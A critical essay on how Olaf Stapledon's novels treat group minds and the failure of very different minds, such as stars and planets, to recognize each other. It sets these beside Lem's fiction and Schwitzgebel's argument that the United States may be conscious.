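The idea that organization decides whether a group raises or lowers its members was already familiar in psychology. In *The Group Mind* (1920), William McDougall argued that a disorganized crowd makes people cruder and less intelligent, while a group with traditions and specialized roles can lift them above what they would manage alone. Stapledon goes further than McDougall, who did not accept that such a group has a consciousness of its own. Wells had used the phrase "The Mind of the Race" in the full title of his satire *Boon* (1915). Stapledon acknowledges neither man in his preface to *Last and First Men*, so any debt is a guess. In a 1937 letter that Canavan quotes, Wells distanced himself from Stapledon's project, telling him, "You are still trying to get a formula for the whole universe,"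 and saying that he had given up such attempts years before.

### What happens to the individual

Stapledon feared that unions like these could erase their members' individuality, a fear many readers will probably share. His Echinoderms consider surrender to the tribe the supreme temptation, and their greatest religions urge people to be themselves. He answers that the best communities need distinct persons. The narrator of *Last and First Men* says that the racial purpose requires "a wealth of individual fulfilment" before anything else. In the happiest worlds of *Star Maker*, many people spend their lives on eccentric projects, which the community supports for the sake of the few that turn out to be original. Nobody there uses force to stop a lawbreaker who thinks the law is wrong, though his neighbors may shun him until he gives in or wins them over.

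This is a good answer about the ideal, but several of his own examples fit it badly. On one world of bird-flocks, a party that wants a world-mind fights a party of individualists. The individualists start the killing. The other side wins by using radio to break up its enemies' minds and reorganize many of their birds into new, loyal flocks. This is a very clear case of swallowing individuals, yet the Englishman treats the outcome as an advance and calls the worlds where flocks fared badly "less fortunate".

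The Last Men are gentler, but they leave little room for disagreement. According to Standard Ebooks, serious conflicts between what their people want as individuals and what they want as group minds have become very rare, because people are learning to trust the larger mind. Nobody has seriously criticized a proposal from the College of Organizers, which plans their customs, for millions of years. When the survivors of a terrible space voyage refuse to join in the mental life of the species, the narrator calls the refusal insane. He may be right, since they have plainly suffered a breakdown. But if everyone defers to the same source, a million million people start to resemble the judges who always vote together, however much their temperaments vary.

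Such a mind would have trouble noticing that it had gone wrong. *Star Maker* includes worlds with highly developed communal minds that become obsessed with community itself. They stifle whatever doesn't fit their culture and then wage religious wars to spread it across the galaxy. They seem perfectly sane and virtuous to themselves, and at times they nearly convince the travelers. Stapledon says that these mad worlds gradually lose the ability to examine their own motives, which fits his preface, where, as Canavan notes, he defends the "self-critical self-consciousness of the human species".

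Canavan reads the novel as an attempt to cover every possible relation between the individual, the collective and the universe, in which each larger whole creates a desire for one larger still. On this reading, the troubles that drove Stapledon to write grow with each step up. Canavan takes the phrase "vast social melancholy" from the critic Fredric Jameson, who sees it alternating in Stapledon with a joy in existence and productive work, and adds that the melancholy always seems to predominate. The joy deserves more weight in the case of group minds, because the Last Men's pleasure in each other's company does not depend on whether the species survives. But union cannot save them when a disaster to the sun dooms Neptune. As their civilization and their minds decay, they keep trying to scatter the seeds of new life among the stars. By then they no longer understand why it matters, and continue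 out of loyalty to a decision they made "in a former and more enlightened state".

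## Can very different minds recognize each other at all?

In *Last and First Men*, neither species gains much from learning that the other can think. Seven years later, Stapledon told a second story of failed recognition in "Stars and Vermin", the eleventh chapter of *Star Maker* (1937), and this one ends in peace. A telepathic league of inhabited planets called the Galactic Society of Worlds has spread across the galaxy. It surrounds suitable stars with rings of artificial planets and breaks up others for their atomic energy, without knowing that the stars are alive and conscious.

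### How a galaxy missed its stars

The novel's travelers miss it too. In the previous chapter they watch the galaxy's history at great speed, and the stars look to them like tiny creatures noticing one another from afar. They begin to think the whole galaxy must be alive, but reject the idea because they believe life can exist only on planets. Like the Martian raiders, they trust a rule about which bodies can have minds over what they see, though unlike the raiders they aren't excusing a massacre.

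The Society tries to send a star and its planets to a neighboring galaxy, but just as the star begins to gather speed, it explodes and burns up every world around it. Soon another sun explodes, one whose output engineers had been trying to increase. The Society stops interfering with the stars, but the explosions continue, always at stars with planets. It moves some populations to stars that should be too old to explode. Old stars then start throwing out plumes of burning gas, which sweep around as the stars turn. If a plume misses some of the planets, it gradually comes into line with them.

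In Stapledon's account, a star's outer layers are living tissue, with a digestive layer, a layer that serves as a brain, and sense organs that respond to faint light and to the pull of other stars. The star moves through space by its own will, in what he compares to a dance. It chooses the path that astronomers predict from the principle of least action. Roughly stated, the principle is that a moving body takes the path that minimizes a physical quantity called the action. The star follows this path because it finds it beautiful.

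An undisturbed star therefore does what a mindless ball of gas would do. The stars' telepathic influence on one another's development could have been another clue, but astronomers had worked out their laws from stars already under this influence, so nothing looked odd. The Society's ignorance is much easier to forgive than that of the Martians, who had buildings, radio signals and a town's evacuation to explain away.

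The stars drew the Society's attention only when the Society hurt them. A star that the planets had pushed off course seemed to the other stars to be a dangerous lunatic, and the star itself half believed it was sinning. The first star to explode was terrified, and others copied it. Some people in the Society had long suspected that the stars were trying to get rid of their planets, but the idea seemed too fantastic. It became more credible when they noticed that each outburst lasted until the planets were gone. That is good evidence that the stars had a goal but weaker evidence that they had minds, since a thermostat also keeps working until it reaches its target.

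The Society tried to reach the stars by telepathy and got no answer. Most of the worlds gave up and prepared to die gracefully. A few that specialized in psychology kept trying, and succeeded with help from another galaxy, where worlds and stars had already begun to recognize each other. They made contact through their most abstract experience of beauty, which was the nearest thing they had to a star's delight in its path.

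The stars also had something to learn, because they had regarded the planets as vermin. They had a private reason for disgust, since nearly every young star carries parasites made of flame, some of them intelligent. Each star hides the infestation and believes that it is the only sufferer. If the stars had told each other about their parasites, they might have been readier to believe that small things living off a star could think. The cloudlets lost useful evidence in much the same way, by suppressing any thought unfit for the public mind.

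### Why this war ended

Once the stars realized what they were fighting, they split into two parties. The majority argued that creatures with such a violent history must be devils and that the killing should go on. The minority thought the planets, like the stars, wanted to understand the cosmos more fully, and that the planets' long acquaintance with evil might have taught them something. The Society did not retaliate while the stars went on destroying worlds. As opinion slowly changed, the stars first left the planets alone, then clumsily tried to befriend them. Eventually every star wanted planets of its own, but by then few stars were still in their prime.

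The Second Men's peace offers had failed because only one side recognized the other. In the galaxy, both sides came to recognize each other, and no home planet could wipe out those who had changed their minds. They also had an intermediary that had been through the same thing. Stapledon develops this further in the next chapter, where the most advanced galaxies try to tell younger ones about their stars before a war begins. In many of the older galaxies, peace had come only after both sides had declined beyond recovery.

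The biggest difference is telepathy. The Martians and the Second Men had to judge each other by their actions, whereas the worlds could eventually share some of what a star felt. A star's conduct had suggested a purpose, but only direct contact convinced the Society, so the happy ending is much less useful to anyone without telepathy.

Even a mind that feels what another creature feels, through telepathy, can badly misjudge what sort of creature it is. In the thirteenth chapter, a joint mind formed by about twenty galaxies senses crude hungers for warmth, movement and contact. It assumes they come from microbes in some primeval sea and impatiently tries to ignore them. They actually come from the nebulae, the immense clouds of gas that existed before the stars. A nebula doesn't notice a period as short as a thousand years, and its messages to its neighbors take millions of years to arrive.

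Stapledon took seriously the possibility that aliens might be better than humans. In a lecture on world citizenship, which Canavan quotes from the Liverpool archive, he said he was loyal to humanity only because it was the best thing he knew. He added, "If Martians arrive, and prove better than Man, I put them first."

This principle is generous, but somebody has to decide who is better, and on Venus the Fifth Men decided in their own favor. It also doesn't protect a mind that is merely different, or somewhat worse. The stars and planets made peace because each had something the other lacked, without ever settling which of them was superior.

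### Are the aliens too familiar?

Parrinder (2012) argues in *The Earth is My Footstool* that none of Stapledon's creatures is beyond human comprehension, and that all the non-human ones can eventually join humanity in one communal mind. He grants that this may look like human solipsism on a larger scale, but he finds Stapledon's case for a wider human outlook urgent.

Stapledon's wording supports him. The eighth chapter of the Standard Ebooks text calls the Martian mind "different, yet at bottom identical" to minds on Earth. In *Star Maker*, the stars discover that the planets' nature is "at bottom identical with their own". In both books, then, the two sides have something in common to find.

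Stapledon tries to keep the stars strange. He warns that even speaking of their thoughts or desires probably makes them too human. Very old stars become coldly aloof, and the worlds never learn whether this is wisdom or some kind of breakdown. But the stars also feel shame, keep guilty secrets and form political parties. Parrinder is right about the story, which needs the two sides to understand each other. He is less convincing about what it is like to be a star, which Stapledon says he can describe only through misleading human metaphors.

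Though the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about aliens that nobody can understand, he criticizes *Star Maker* on theological grounds instead. His 1987 essay, as summarized in Science Fiction Studies, calls the book a great failure. Lem argues that if the creator was free to make any universe, it cared more about art and play than about its creatures' happiness. If it had to obey some higher rule, nobody knows why the cosmos turned out as it did.

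In his 1986 essay on *Last and First Men*, also summarized in *Science Fiction Studies*, Lem praises the book's overall design but criticizes its treatment of technology. Csicsery-Ronay (1986) reports in *Editorial Introduction* that Lem considered Stapledon the only significant science fiction writer of the previous half century.

Lem challenges Stapledon better in his novels than in his essays. In *Solaris* (1961), scientists study a planet-wide ocean that reaches into their minds and confronts them with living copies of people from their most painful memories. In *Lem at Amazon*, Lem explains that he wanted to remove everything that would let readers treat the ocean as a person. He says earlier science fiction usually assumed that humans would eventually work out the rules of the aliens' game, which was most often war. He also thought we should call the ocean neither "thinking" nor "non-thinking",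 though it certainly acted.

In *Star Maker*, the war begins to end when one mind gets inside another. The ocean in *Solaris* also gets inside human minds, but the scientists understand it no better afterwards. According to the critic David Field, in a summary from *Science Fiction Studies*, the harder they study it, the more they see only reflections of themselves.

*The Invincible* (1964) comes even closer to the Martians. A spaceship crew meets swarms of tiny metal "flies", descended from machines that an alien ship left behind millions of years earlier. Hayles (2020), in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, explains that they run on sunlight, are almost identical and together produce enormously powerful electromagnetic fields. Each one needs only a few simple rules. A Martian cloud fits most of this description, but Stapledon makes it a conscious individual with a religion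 and a bad conscience. Hayles credits Lem's swarm with collective intelligence but not superior intellect. The officer Rohan concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us", which is a reason to leave the flies alone whether or not they have a mind.

Lem's approach also has a weakness, because if a being is completely opaque, nobody can tell whether humans have failed to recognize a mind or have correctly found nothing they would call one. Culture.pl's *Lem's anti-contact story* blames the failure in *Solaris* on human culture rather than on the ocean. This goes further than Lem's own remarks, which leave open whether ideas such as thinking apply to the ocean.

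In a 1948 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, Stapledon maintained that all sufficiently "awakened" beings would share the same values, and dismissed any other view as nonsense. The astronomer Ian Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, replies that this is little more than an assertion. He thinks it at least as likely that intelligences with separate evolutionary histories would be too different to deal with each other constructively. Humanity's descendants on different planets might find it easier, because they would share an origin.

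Crawford's doubt is about cooperation, which requires more than recognition. Two species could each know that the other thinks and still have nothing useful to discuss. Crawford mentions a possible standoff based on fear or incomprehension, but expects it would not last. In Stapledon's story, the electric fence between the Martians and the Second Men lasted, on and off, for three hundred thousand years, but it eventually failed, which partly supports Crawford.

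The astronomer George Djorgovski (2025) thinks the difficulty begins with the human imagination. In *Imagining the Alien*, he argues that nearly all imagined aliens are based on terrestrial animals and human history, and names Lem among the few exceptions. Pets cannot understand human science although they evolved on the same planet, and humans might similarly fail to understand advanced aliens. Djorgovski doesn't discuss Stapledon, whose cloudlets only partly fit his description of imagined aliens. Their bodies owe little to any animal, but their crusade, guilt and army come from human history. Djorgovski also sees the old fears of aliens in popular reactions to artificial intelligence, and calls AI "the new Martians".

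### Must a mind be built like one's own?

The Martians assumed that only a body like theirs, held together by radiation, could be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who hold that minds are wholly the product of physical things, should reject this kind of assumption. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) says a materialist will probably agree that rabbits are conscious, because their brains and bodies are a lot like ours. He argues that a materialist should also accept that aliens who behaved very much as humans do would be conscious, even with quite different insides, because denying this would be "Earthly chauvinism".

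Schwitzgebel then imagines stranger aliens. The supersquid's brain is spread among its tentacles, which can detach and stay in touch by light signals. Another alien looks like a woolly mammoth but has a colony of insects in place of a brain. Both talk and act like intelligent people. The supersquid closely resembles the Martian cloudlet, and the mammoth resembles the swarms of *Star Maker*. If both are conscious, then a mind does not need a body in one piece, and its parts may be animals. Schwitzgebel calls the prejudice against scattered bodies "contiguism", the opposite of the Martians' prejudice against bodies in one piece.

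The last step is to look for groups on Earth that meet the same standard. The United States, taken as one large object with people among its parts, processes information, pursues goals and monitors itself. Schwitzgebel (2012) adds in *New Paper in Draft* that the country's representations respond to its surroundings without an outside user assigning their meaning, and that it issues reports and criticisms of itself. A materialist who accepts the rabbits and the strange aliens therefore needs a reason to leave out the United States.

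Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that anyone accept the conclusion. A reader could instead reject materialism, look for a relevant difference between the country and the aliens, or take the argument as a reason to distrust this style of metaphysics.

The most obvious difference is that the country's parts are already conscious. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed a rule against minds made of other minds, partly to keep swarms of bees from counting as single creatures that feel pain. Schwitzgebel answers with a thought experiment from Ned Block, in which tiny conscious beings somewhere in space operate ships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A traveler eats and breathes in that region until these ships have replaced all the matter in her brain. Her brain works as before, so it would be odd if she had stopped being conscious just because the ships had conscious beings inside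 them.

François Kammerer (2015) offers a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*. Under this rule, a group with conscious members is not itself conscious if it works as it does only because some of those members have conscious thoughts about the group. People pay taxes and join the army because they have an idea of the United States. A neuron has no idea of the person it belongs to, and the beings in Block's ships need not have one either.

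In his reply to Kammerer, Schwitzgebel objects that the rule may not exclude every group that actually exists, that it looks tailored to avoid an unwelcome result, and that it makes a group's consciousness depend, strangely, on details inside its members. Under the rule, two groups could behave identically, yet only the one whose members had never heard of their group could be conscious.

Under Kammerer's rule, an ordinary cloudlet could be conscious if its subvital units have no thoughts about it. The rule would probably exclude the Martian public mind, because the cloudlets shape that mind by censoring whatever they think unworthy of it. Stapledon's story can't refute the rule, because he simply declares the public mind conscious, but it does make the rule look less natural. If such a being existed and reported experiences that no single cloudlet had, it would seem high-handed to dismiss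 the reports because its members knew about it.

The case for consciousness is weaker for the United States than for the cloudlet. Schwitzgebel (2016) repeats in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the country meets all plausible materialist criteria, but there is no agreed theory of what makes matter conscious. A correct theory might require faster or tighter connections than a nation has. Still, the Martian raiders would have needed such a theory too. They never explained why signals between floating particles could produce experience when signals between touching cells could not.

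### Two ways to be wrong

Someone judging whether a thing has a mind can fail to recognize a mind that exists or attribute one to something that has none. Nearly everybody makes the first mistake about the United States if it is conscious, and Schwitzgebel's argument leads to the second if it isn't.

On Earth, the Martians denied that the bipeds had minds, which led them to attribute one to the radio transmitters. They were using the wrong test, and being more willing to recognize minds wouldn't have helped, because they already believed that glass and metal had one.

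People have made the second mistake about Mars itself. Djorgovski recounts that in 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw a network of lines on the planet. A mistranslation turned his "channels" into "canals", and Percival Lowell mapped the lines, which were an optical illusion, as the irrigation works of a dying civilization. Early in the twentieth century, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed they had picked up radio signals from Mars, but they were listening at frequencies that cannot pass through the upper atmosphere. Stapledon's Martians also found an alien mind in radio waves, but theirs were real signals from the other planet.

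Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each one does. None of these writers calculates this, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose something has a mind with probability p. Let D be the harm of treating a mind as an object, and A the harm of needlessly treating an object as a mind. The expected harm is pD if we use the thing and (1 − p)A if we spare it. Sparing it is therefore better whenever p is greater than A/(A + D). If D is 99 times A, sparing it is better whenever the chance that it has a mind is above 1%.

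The Society of Worlds might have spared its stars on these grounds, long before it had proof. But it would have had to apply the same caution to planets, oceans and clouds of gas, and a civilization that spares everything that might conceivably think has very little left to live on. It needs some evidence to tell which of these things think, and undisturbed stars don't provide any.

The calculation also assumes that people treat a thing better once they believe it has a mind. The Martians did the opposite, first with the transmitters and later with human beings.
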